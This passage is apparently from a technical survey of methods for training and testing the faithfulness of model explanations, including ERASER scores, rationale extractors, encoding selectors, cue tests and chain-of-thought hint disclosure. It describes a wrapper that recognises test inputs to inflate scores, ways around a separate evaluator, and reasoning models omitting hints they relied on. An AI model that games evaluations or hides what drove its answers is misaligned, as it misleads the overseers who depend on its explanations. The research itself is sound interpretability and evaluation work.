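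Their remedy is an attacker, a second selector that looks for words which make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give each label a probability of 50% on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker may also pick real evidence, such as a word of praise in a mostly negative review, but Liu and colleagues argue that praise occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the predictor sees the same words equally often with a target of 1 and a target of 0.5, so it still ends up at least 75% confident.

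The attacker succeeded very often against Lei and colleagues' design without this extra training, but only around 50% of the time with it. The training aimed directly at lowering this success rate, so agreement with human rationales is a more informative test. When highlights covered about 10% of the text, their token F1 for appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 (out of 100). F1 also rose in the other eight beer settings, though by less than a point in one. Each text result comes from a single random seed. Training against the attacker does nothing to bring "great" into the highlight if "superb" is enough, so it fixes a different fault from the complement predictor.

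### Putting the metrics into the loss

Instead of hiding the rest of the text from the predictor, a developer can let an ordinary classifier read everything, train an extractor to score each word's importance, and add the faithfulness metrics to the training loss. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, minimize a sum of four terms:

total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

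The task loss is the cross-entropy of the classifier's answer on the full text, which is the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct label. The next two terms compare this with its cross-entropy on shortened texts:

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m_c, cross-entropy on full text − cross-entropy on complement) + m_c

sufficiency loss = max(−m_s, cross-entropy on rationale − cross-entropy on full text) + m_s

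Lowering the first loss raises comprehensiveness, and lowering the second improves sufficiency. The margins m_c and m_s limit how far each term can fall. Chan and colleagues average both terms over several highlight lengths. They measure confidence in the correct label because the classifier's prediction keeps changing during training. The plausibility loss is the cross-entropy between the extractor's score for each word and the human annotations.

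In the film review, with m_c set to 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.95 when the model highlights only "superb" and 0.14 when it highlights both "superb" and "great". This loss strongly favors the longer highlight, which Lei and colleagues' training objective barely favored.

The two faithfulness losses do not always train the extractor, though. Picking the highest-scoring words also blocks the gradient, so if the classifier and the extractor are separate networks, these losses change only the classifier, and the extractor learns only from the human marks. UNIREX also has a version in which the two networks share most of their layers, and all the losses update the shared layers.

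*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses similar losses but also trains the extractor with them. It adjusts the word scores according to the loss, checks which words would then enter or leave the highlight, and uses that change as an estimated gradient. The table compares the two methods with integrated gradients, a standard way to compute word importance that needs no extra training. Task performance is accuracy on CoS-E and F1 on e-SNLI.

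| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (token F1) | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.378 | 0.48 | 63.6 |
| CoS-E | UNIREX, shared layers | 0.390 | 0.424 | 0.69 | 62.1 |
| CoS-E | REFER, all losses | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.69 | 64.2 |
| CoS-E | REFER, no plausibility loss | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.38 | 63.2 |
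| e-SNLI | Integrated gradients | 0.308 | 0.414 | 0.38 | 90.8 |
| e-SNLI | UNIREX, shared layers | 0.353 | 0.356 | 0.77 | 90.6 |
| e-SNLI | REFER, all losses | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.81 | 91.1 |
| e-SNLI | REFER, no plausibility loss | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.44 | 90.7 |

The drop in task performance is small, at most 1.5 points here. But REFER's gains are almost entirely in sufficiency. When trained with all its loss terms, it has the same comprehensiveness as the untrained baseline on e-SNLI and little more than half the baseline's on CoS-E. On these figures, UNIREX is the better choice for highlights that leave nothing out, even though its sufficiency on CoS-E is worse than the baseline's.

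The headline results of both papers don't show this because they use a composite score, which rescales each metric between the worst and best method in the comparison, then averages faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. On CoS-E, REFER with all its losses scores 0.81, even though its comprehensiveness is just over half the baseline's. REFER's abstract reports a 3% gain over earlier methods on that dataset, but the best version of UNIREX also scores 0.81 in the paper's detailed results.

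Chan and colleagues also tested each faithfulness loss separately on SST. Training on sufficiency alone gave a comprehensiveness of 0.166, and training on comprehensiveness alone gave 0.350 but a poor sufficiency of 0.310. Training on both gave a comprehensiveness of 0.302 and a sufficiency of 0.113. A developer who trains only for sufficiency should therefore not expect complete highlights.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, highlight whole sentences and use a reward based on labels rather than confidence:

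reward = answers unchanged with only the highlight − answers unchanged with only the complement − deviation from a target length

They added this reward to a model that was already learning from human rationales. On FEVER, its accuracy at judging claims barely changed (89.4% to 89.6%), but the share of claims where it got both the label and the whole explanation right fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. Precision against the human rationales fell from 94.0 to 92.8 and recall from 93.8 to 93.7, as would be expected if the model had started marking extra sentences. Atanasova and colleagues point out that many FEVER claims have several acceptable explanations. Some of the extra sentences may therefore be real evidence that the annotators' chosen explanation did not include, so the lower score may partly reflect more complete highlights. On MultiRC and the film reviews, the same reward raised agreement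 with people by up to one F1 point.

### Scores that were also training targets

UNIREX's comprehensiveness loss is essentially ERASER's comprehensiveness score on a logarithmic scale. A better score after training shows that the optimization worked, but this could have happened in several ways. The extractor might have found more of the words that the classifier relied on. The classifier might have come to rely on the words that the extractor picks, which also makes the highlights more faithful. Or the classifier might have learned to lose confidence when words are missing, while still classifying complete texts much as before.

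An experiment by Chan and colleagues helps to separate these. They replaced the extractor with fixed rules for choosing words and trained the classifier with the faithfulness losses on SST. Comprehensiveness was 0.119 for the untrained baseline, 0.171 with random words, 0.232 with the words people had marked, and 0.242 with the reverse choice, which favours unmarked words. Accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 94.1%. So the loss raised the score even for highlights that people would not consider evidence. Sufficiency was harder to improve this way. It was 0.327 with random words and 0.357 with the reverse choice, both worse than the baseline's 0.258.

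The baseline was also weak. Integrated gradients becomes more accurate with more steps, but Chan and colleagues used three because more would have been too slow for training. With 1,000 steps and no faithfulness training, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.278 on SST, close to the 0.302 and 0.319 of the two main versions of UNIREX. Most of the apparent gain in comprehensiveness could therefore come from a better estimate of what an ordinary classifier already relies on. UNIREX's clearest advantage here is that it produces a highlight over 2,000 times faster than the 1,000-step method.

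Chan and colleagues also tested the SST models on tasks the models had not been trained on. In detecting hate speech, the version with separate networks had an F1 of only about 10 out of 100, yet it beat the baseline on comprehensiveness (0.167 versus 0.135) and sufficiency (0.115 versus 0.245, where lower is better). They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but the result would look the same if the classifier had learned a general response to shortened texts.

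REFER's scores also vary with whether the answer is right. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.049 for correct answers and 0.157 for wrong ones, so the highlights supported the answer less well when it was wrong, which is when a reader would most want to know what happened.

Yu and colleagues' complement predictor provides a stricter check than UNIREX's loss. UNIREX trains the classifier that judges the complement to become unsure about it, whereas the complement predictor learns to find whatever evidence remains. But because the predictor is still part of the training, the selector may learn to exploit that particular predictor's weaknesses. An even stricter test would freeze the selector, train a new predictor on the complements and measure how well it performs.

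### Choosing a setup

The first decision is whether to hide the unselected text from the predictor. Hiding it guarantees that those words cannot reach the predictor directly, but can greatly reduce accuracy. Chan and colleagues tested a pipeline that separately trains a second classifier on highlights from the first. Its accuracy on SST was 78.8%, compared with 93.8% for a classifier that read the full text. Part of the loss may come from very short highlights, since the results were averaged over lengths from 1% to 50% of the text. Separate training removes one cause of codes, because the network that supplies the highlights is not rewarded for improving the second classifier's performance.

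Joint training usually keeps more accuracy but needs a safeguard such as a complement predictor or an attacker. For the Ubuntu questions, Yu and colleagues compromised by first training a classifier on the full text. They then froze it and used it as both the predictor and the complement predictor while training the selector, before finally training all the networks together. This made training much more stable than starting all the networks from scratch.

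The length budget has to be large enough to hold all the evidence. People marked about 18% of the words in Yu and colleagues' beer reviews, so a highlight of 10% could not have covered all the marked words. But a larger budget can also let in more words that aren't evidence. When Liu and colleagues raised the length of Lei-style highlights for smell from 10% to 30% of the text, recall rose from 52% to 77% but precision fell from 81% to 39%. The average length of exhaustive human rationales is a better guide for setting the budget than that of ordinary ones, even if only a small sample of exhaustive ones is available.

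The classifier's confidence on an empty text gives a natural limit for the margin in the comprehensiveness loss. In the film example, that confidence is 0.40, so removing all the evidence raises the cross-entropy by 0.86. If the margin is 1, the loss is still above zero, and training can lower it further only by making the classifier more confident of "negative" without the highlighted words than with no review at all. A margin of 0.86 or less avoids this. Atanasova and colleagues' reward has a related weakness. If the model's default answer is right, the model still gives that answer without the highlighted words, even when the highlight contains everything relevant.

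Human rationales make highlights much more plausible, and without them, Atanasova and colleagues' other training signals did not produce good agreement with people. But human rationales can also make a highlight a poorer guide to the model's answer. Chan and colleagues added them to the training of an existing selector and predictor, and the resulting highlights closely matched the human ones. People who guessed the model's label from those highlights were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one review, the human highlight marked "bad" and "ridiculous", and the model's highlight was similar, but the predictor called the review positive.

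Training requires few human rationales. On SST, UNIREX's extractors reached an AUPRC of about 0.75 when only 0.5% of the training examples (about 35 sentences) had human rationales, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when all of them did. A team with a limited annotation budget could therefore spend most of it on a test set in which people mark all the evidence.

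## How high scores are reached without better rationales

ERASER's two scores depend on how the model responds to unnatural texts. Deleting "superb" and "great" from the film review leaves "The acting is and the photography is", and the rationale alone is two words long. A classifier trained on whole reviews has had no training on fragments like these, so its confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the evidence is gone.

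Experiments on image classifiers show how large this effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information therefore remained, but the ordinary classifier had never learned to use it in that form. Text classifiers have the same problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained only on complete texts did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always guesses the most common label.

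Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual complaint about removing words to test their importance needs a better argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence, and that the problem is what determines the size of the drop. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, someone replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model's confidence on the placeholder determines the importance score, but that confidence depends largely on the model's random starting weights and the developer's settings. People who read the score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

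### A wrapper that recognizes the test

If a program can tell cut-up texts from whole ones, it can treat them differently without changing anything that users see. Hsia and colleagues built such a program as follows:

1. They took a trained classifier and a method that highlights the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores.
2. From every training text they made two more inputs, the rationale alone and the complement.
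3. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognize which kind of input it had received. For a cut-up text, it also had to work out which label the classifier had given the original. With two labels, this makes five cases.
4. They put both networks inside a wrapper. If the detector reports a whole text, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal output. If it reports the rationale for a label, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in that label. If it reports the complement for a label, the wrapper returns 0 for that label and 1 for another.

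These are the best possible responses. In Hsia and colleagues' convention, where a higher sufficiency is better, the confidence on the full input cancels when the two scores are added:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = (confidence on rationale − confidence on full input) + (confidence on full input − confidence on complement) = confidence on rationale − confidence on complement

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when the model is certain of its label given the rationale and assigns that label zero probability given the complement. In the film review, the highlight "superb" originally has a sum of 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03. With a perfect detector, the same highlight gets a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.05, which add up to 1 even though the highlight still leaves out "great".

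The table shows the results on ERASER's film reviews. Higher is better for both scores, and the classifier's F1 was 92.4 throughout.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
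| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Random highlights with the wrapper beat every real method without it on both scores. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the classifier's confidence on the rationale alone already averaged 85.8%. Its confidence on the rest of the input averaged 77.7%, so that could drop a lot.

The detector was right on 85% to 94% of inputs from the film reviews, depending on the highlighting method. On BoolQ with LIME, it was right on 99.8% of inputs, and the sum of the two scores rose from 0.16 to 1.00. When the detector misclassifies a whole text as cut-up, the wrapper can change the prediction. On MultiRC with attention, for example, F1 fell only slightly, from 71.4 to 70.3, while comprehensiveness rose from 0.28 to 0.68.

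### A separate evaluator

One response is to use something other than the model under test to do the scoring. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X to catch selectors that encode the label in their choice of highlight. In one of the paper's examples, a jointly trained selector and predictor called L2X recognized handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector recognized the digit and passed it to the predictor through the pixel's position.

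EVAL-X trains a separate network, the evaluator, on inputs in which every feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because these gaps are unrelated to the label, the evaluator can't learn a code from them, but it does learn to handle incomplete inputs. The tester then gives the evaluator the highlights and measures its accuracy. With L2X's single pixels, it got 11.4% of digits right, about the same as guessing. Jethani and colleagues' own selector, REAL-X, learns alongside a predictor that is also trained on random gaps. With REAL-X's highlights, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

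Hsia and colleagues found two ways around this test on the film reviews. They counted an encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the original model's. Their first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it gets the classifier's label and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted tokens and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier.

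These highlights use nothing from the classifier except its label. If the classifier had ignored the praise in a review and relied on the "9/10" at the end, the method would still highlight "superb", and EVAL-X would give that highlight a good score.

The second method queries the evaluator and highlights a single word that makes the evaluator produce the classifier's label. If such a word exists in every review, the evaluator's accuracy equals the classifier's. A developer without access to the evaluator can train substitutes, since the training procedure and data are known. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose the highlights by a vote among them. The real evaluator was right 83.0% of the time with 50 tokens and 91.0% with 100.

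### What makes a highlight a code

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers cases as different as a highlight made of real words of praise and a pixel that stands for a digit. A highlight encodes the label if a reader can learn more about the label from the selector's choice of the highlighted features than from the features themselves.

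One of their examples can be described with three coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* lands heads, the label matches *a* 90% of the time. If *c* lands tails, the label matches *b* 90% of the time. A selector takes all three as input and reveals *a* when *c* is heads and *b* when *c* is tails, but never reveals *c*. Someone who knows only that *a* is heads should give the label "heads" a probability of 70%. Someone who also knows that the selector chose *a* can infer that *c* is heads and should give it 90%. The extra 20 percentage points come from the selection, so the highlight encodes.

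Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding highlight can get the best possible EVAL-X score. The proof assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are exactly right and that the score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is compatible with the results of Hsia and colleagues, who used trained evaluators and measured accuracy and a related ranking score. A highlight can lead to the right label every time without leading to the right probability, and a trained evaluator makes mistakes that a developer can search for.

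The proof also has little bearing on short highlights, which may be unable to reach the best score. The table gives the scores for the coins, and values nearer zero are better.

| What the highlight reveals | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| *c* and the coin that the label follows | No | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that the label follows | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 |

If the highlight may contain only one coin, the highlight that encodes scores highest. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information that the selection adds. Multiplying that information by 20 lowers the second score to −2.48 and leaves the other two unchanged. They prove that, with a large enough multiplier, every highlight that doesn't encode scores above every one that does. In practice, another trained network has to estimate the information, and the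 penalty multiplies its errors by 20 too.

The coin example also shows a gap in comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives the correct probabilities for any set of visible coins. When *c* is heads and the selector reveals only *a*, the complement is *b* and *c*, which carry no information about the label. The model's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the same level as with no coins visible. Comprehensiveness is as high as it can be, even though the highlight omits *c*, the coin that determined which of the others mattered. A complement predictor would fail to detect the omission for the same reason. Sufficiency does detect it, because confidence on *a* alone is only 0.7.

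Jethani and colleagues give a medical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that highlights only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

### Retraining after removal

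Hooker and colleagues dealt with unnatural inputs through a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the pixels ranked most important in both the training and the test images, then trains new classifiers from scratch. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels were informative. In a small test with 16 features, only four of them informative, they ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed the twelve uninformative features without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

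Redundant evidence also delays the fall in accuracy, which may not happen until every copy of the evidence is removed. ROAR is therefore sensitive to explanations that omit evidence in the data, whether or not the original classifier used it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one that produced the explanations. It may learn to use words that the original ignored.

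Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining can also teach the new classifier to read a code. If a selector signals the label by the position of the words it picks, removing those words leaves gaps that carry the same signal. In the coin example, by contrast, ROAR gives the encoding highlight a perfect score because the rest of the input is uninformative.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR scores by blurring maps of pixel importance, which can only destroy information about how the classifier decides. The blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. The reason appears to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, retrained classifiers were right 71% of the time after losing half the pixels at random, but only 28% after losing the same area as one rectangle. Text highlights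 that remove whole passages could have a similar advantage over those that remove scattered words, but these experiments tested only images.

### Training on randomly masked texts

Hase and colleagues change how they train the model that they want to explain. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses a similar method and reports no loss of performance, though training took about twice as many passes through the data.

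How words are removed from a text matters for models that haven't been trained on masked texts. Hase and colleagues compared five methods. Replacing words with a mask token, or blocking the model's attention to them, did the least damage. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse in one of their comparisons. After models were trained on masked texts, the differences almost disappeared.

This repair makes an honest model's scores easier to interpret, because the model has learned from data how to respond to incomplete texts. But it does not protect against a developer who puts Hsia and colleagues' wrapper around the trained model. A tester who has only the scores would not know the wrapper was there.

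*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines random masking with a limit on how much the test may remove. A copy of the model is fine-tuned on inputs with random gaps, up to a fixed share. The test then removes a random part of the highlight, never more than that share. Because the training gaps do not depend on any explanation, the copy cannot learn a code from them, and the same copy can be used to test every highlighting method. However, like ROAR, the test evaluates a model that differs from the original.

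Zheng and colleagues tested their metric, F-Fidelity, by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations from standard methods, which gave them a known order from best to worst. A correlation of −1 meant a perfect ranking. On one set of images, F-Fidelity reached −0.60, while the plain removal score ranked the explanations nearly backwards, at 0.81, and ROAR did worse, at 0.99. On short film-review snippets, the plain score ranked them perfectly. Unnatural inputs may therefore do less harm when a tester compares explanations of one ordinary text classifier than when the classifier changes.

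### Replacements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original scores. Kamp and colleagues warn that sufficiency can involve inputs unlike the training data, but they still compute it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* presents both ERASER scores as ways to judge highlights. It also describes REV, which measures how much label-relevant information an explanation adds, without removing parts of the text.

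Other recent work changes how the test removes evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, reports "soft" versions of the two scores alongside the originals. These disturb each token according to its importance weight, so they need no cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted words. But a partly disturbed text may be just as unfamiliar to the model as one with words deleted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which tests chains of thought, blocks attention instead of deleting text.

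Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Making masked texts familiar to the model removes one source of error from a sufficiency score, but the score still does not test whether the rationale is complete.

### Would ordinary training find the same solutions?

Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper deliberately. It proves that high scores are possible without better rationales, but not that a model would reach them through ordinary training. The evidence on whether ordinary training produces codes differs from the evidence on whether it produces inflated ERASER scores.

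The evidence for codes is direct. L2X was not designed to turn a pixel into a signal, but learned to because its training rewarded accurate predictions from few features. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selected never needs more than one. They found similar signs in chest X-rays, where L2X's accuracy on a two-label task fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X.

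REAL-X was designed to prevent codes, but it can still learn one. In Jethani and colleagues' simulations, one feature determined which of the others mattered, as *c* does among the coins. REAL-X highlighted that feature every time, while the three jointly trained methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. But when Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to select only one feature in a similar simulation, it learned to leave out the deciding feature on at least 80% of inputs. In an image task where it could select only one of four patches, it did this on every input. The tight limit on length seems to explain the difference, since a one-feature selection could not include both the deciding feature and the evidence it pointed to.

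Puli and colleagues found the same omission in a language model that had not been trained on any of these scores. They gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its choice on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The reviews followed a fixed template, so this rate may not apply to ordinary text.

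The evidence for inflated ERASER scores is less direct. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on masked texts, using a search that tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness it found averaged 55.8 points for the ordinary models and 31.6 for the models trained on masked texts. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ordinary models were slightly more confident on the best highlights than on the full text, while those trained on masked texts lost 15.4 points of confidence. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores are easier to optimize when the texts are unfamiliar, because more of the possible removals push confidence to an extreme.

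If so, even without a wrapper, ordinary models get some of their high scores from strange inputs. But training on masked texts also teaches a model to find the right label in whatever words remain, so comprehensiveness may be lower because the model really depends less on any one set of words. The comparison cannot separate this change in the model from the removal of an error in the score.

A model trained only for accuracy gains nothing by treating cut-up texts differently. But once the ERASER scores are part of the loss, the model can lower its loss by responding to those texts as the wrapper does. Learning to recognize them should not be hard, since Hsia and colleagues' detector was an ordinary BERT model trained for only three passes through the data. The UNIREX experiment in which comprehensiveness rose even for random highlights fits this explanation. But the rise was far smaller than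 the wrapper's, and the experiment did not test whether the classifier had learned to recognize cut-up texts.

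## Measuring what a written explanation leaves out

ERASER's two scores only work if a tester can cut the rationale out of the input, and most written explanations don't allow this. For example, neither of the two sentences about the dog contains the explanation that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, so the tester can't delete it. Deleting the words that the explanation shares with the sentences ("race", "track" and "yard") would stop the model from comparing the sentences, whether or not it had used the stated reason.

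In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tried to make the sufficiency test usable by turning the explanation into a new input. Many explanations of sentence pairs follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers could extract X and Y and give them to the model as a new pair. One model had decided that a sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it decided that the second sentence did follow from the first, so its stated reason did not support its original answer. The method does not test for omissions. It also worked for at most 45% of the e-SNLI examples, and the researchers could not adapt it to the common-sense questions in CoS-E.

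### Adding a cue instead of deleting text

To find omissions, Atanasova and colleagues insert a word or short phrase into the input and keep the insertions that change the model's answer. The new explanation should mention the insertion, since the model would have answered differently without it. In one example, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and found no contradiction. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

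The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per input. Half came from a model that had learned to fill gaps in similar texts, and half were random adjectives and adverbs. For 31% to 37% of e-SNLI inputs, depending on the model under test, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. For CoS-E, the range was 49% to 59%. Trying more insertions per input would raise these figures, so they are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful.

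In the same year, Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chains of thought. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they used cues favouring a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the answers' positions. The cues swayed the models, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Most later tests of chains of thought use cues of this kind.

A changed answer is good but not conclusive evidence that the cue influenced the model. Atanasova and colleagues note that an insertion could draw the model's attention to another part of the text, which then decides the answer. They argue the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. A model that picks its words partly at random can also change its answer between two runs of the same prompt. Testers usually avoid this by making the model choose the most probable word each time. If the model has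 to run with random sampling, they need several runs with the cue and several without it.

### The four possible outcomes

A cue test has four steps:

1. Run the model without the cue and record its answer.
2. Run it again with the cue and record the new answer and explanation.
3. Record influence, which is whether the answer changed. For a hint, count only changes to the answer that the hint suggests.
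4. Record mention, which is whether the new explanation cites the cue.

Suppose a tester does this for 1,000 cases, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 300 (disclosed reliance) | 200 (undisclosed reliance) | 500 |
| Cue didn't change the answer | 100 (needless mention) | 400 (correct omission) | 500 |
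| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Atanasova and colleagues' test uses only the top row, in which the model disclosed 300 of 500 influential cues, or 60%. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could reach 100% by repeating the whole input in every explanation, but readers could not then tell which cues were influential.

The bottom row reveals this trick. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, combine both rows in a score they call the phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention:

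phi = (300 × 400 − 200 × 100) ÷ √(500 × 500 × 400 × 600) ≈ 0.41

The numerator is the product of the counts for the two good outcomes minus the product of the counts for the two bad ones. The numbers under the square root are the row and column totals. Phi is 1 if the model mentions the cue exactly when the cue changed the answer, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to whether the cue changed the answer. If the model mentions every cue, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which a tester should treat as a score of 0.

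Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected phi cannot exceed 0 if its mentions are statistically unrelated to influence. On Atanasova and colleagues' test, such a model can get a perfect score. But phi penalizes some honest explanations. If a model writes that a professor favours C but that the case for B is stronger, and its answer stays at B, the tester records the mention of the professor as needless.

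### Measuring the degree of influence

Phi treats influence as all or nothing. A cue that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may change the model's choice, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, although its effect is far larger. The original Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore measures how far the probabilities move:

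influence = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each answer

This quantity, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 to 1. The CCT is the correlation between this distance and the mention score, which is still either 0 or 1.

In an example from the 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. The task is to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. At first, the model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers described the building as "grayish", the model gave "follows" a probability of 93.8%, so the influence was 0.94. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation doesn't mention the building's colour, and few people would have guessed that it mattered.

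The CCT can reverse a comparison based only on how often explanations mention influential insertions. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out 24.1% of the influential insertions on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 29.3% on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations seemed more faithful by this measure, but their CCT was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for e-SNLI. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned many insertions whether or not those insertions had affected the answer.

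The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. The phi-CCT needs only the answers and explanations, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in the CCT across the models, datasets and prompts in the 2025 study. The share of influences disclosed accounts for only 9% of that variation.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that many tests of this kind measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They later counted the CCT's use of probabilities in its favour. The CCT's close match with the phi-CCT suggests that the probabilities change little in practice, so the objection applies to both scores. A cue test can show that an explanation left out an influence, but not that the rest of the explanation describes the computation behind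 the answer.

### Short and long explanations

Both correlations depend on how wordy the explanations are and how often the cues change the answer. The table compares two invented styles of explanation. The 1,000 cases above used the longer style.

| Style | Influential cues mentioned | Other cues mentioned | Phi if 500 of 1,000 cues are influential | Phi if 20 of 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
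| Longer | 60% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Shorter | 30% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The longer style scores higher when half the cues are influential, and the shorter one scores slightly higher when few are. With only 20 influential cues, the longer style produces 12 useful mentions and 196 needless ones, so cutting needless mentions matters more to the score than catching another influence. In tests with random insertions, few of the insertions usually influence the answer. On ComVE, where models must identify which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. The model's phi-CCT and CCT scores were higher when Siegel and colleagues asked for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. A developer could therefore raise either score by making explanations shorter, even if they disclosed fewer influences.

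Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, scores an explanation as a guess about which cues influenced the answer. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and for each length they plot the share of influential cues mentioned against the share of other cues mentioned. They add points for a model that mentions nothing and one that mentions everything, draw the outer boundary of all the points, and measure the area below it. An area of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information about influence, and an area of 1 is perfect. The two styles in the table together give an F-AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the longer style alone and 0.63 for the shorter one alone. These values don't depend on how rare influential cues are.

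In a study of 75 models from 13 families, larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones in the same family. But Siegel and colleagues caution that the tasks tested everyday common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones that sound good. The results are weak evidence about cases where people would disapprove of the real reason. F-AUROC measures what a model can disclose across several prompts, while a user normally sees one explanation of one length. For a particular product, the two percentages behind the score and the share of cues that changed the answer are more useful.

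### How often models disclose hints

The most influential figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). It tested two reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

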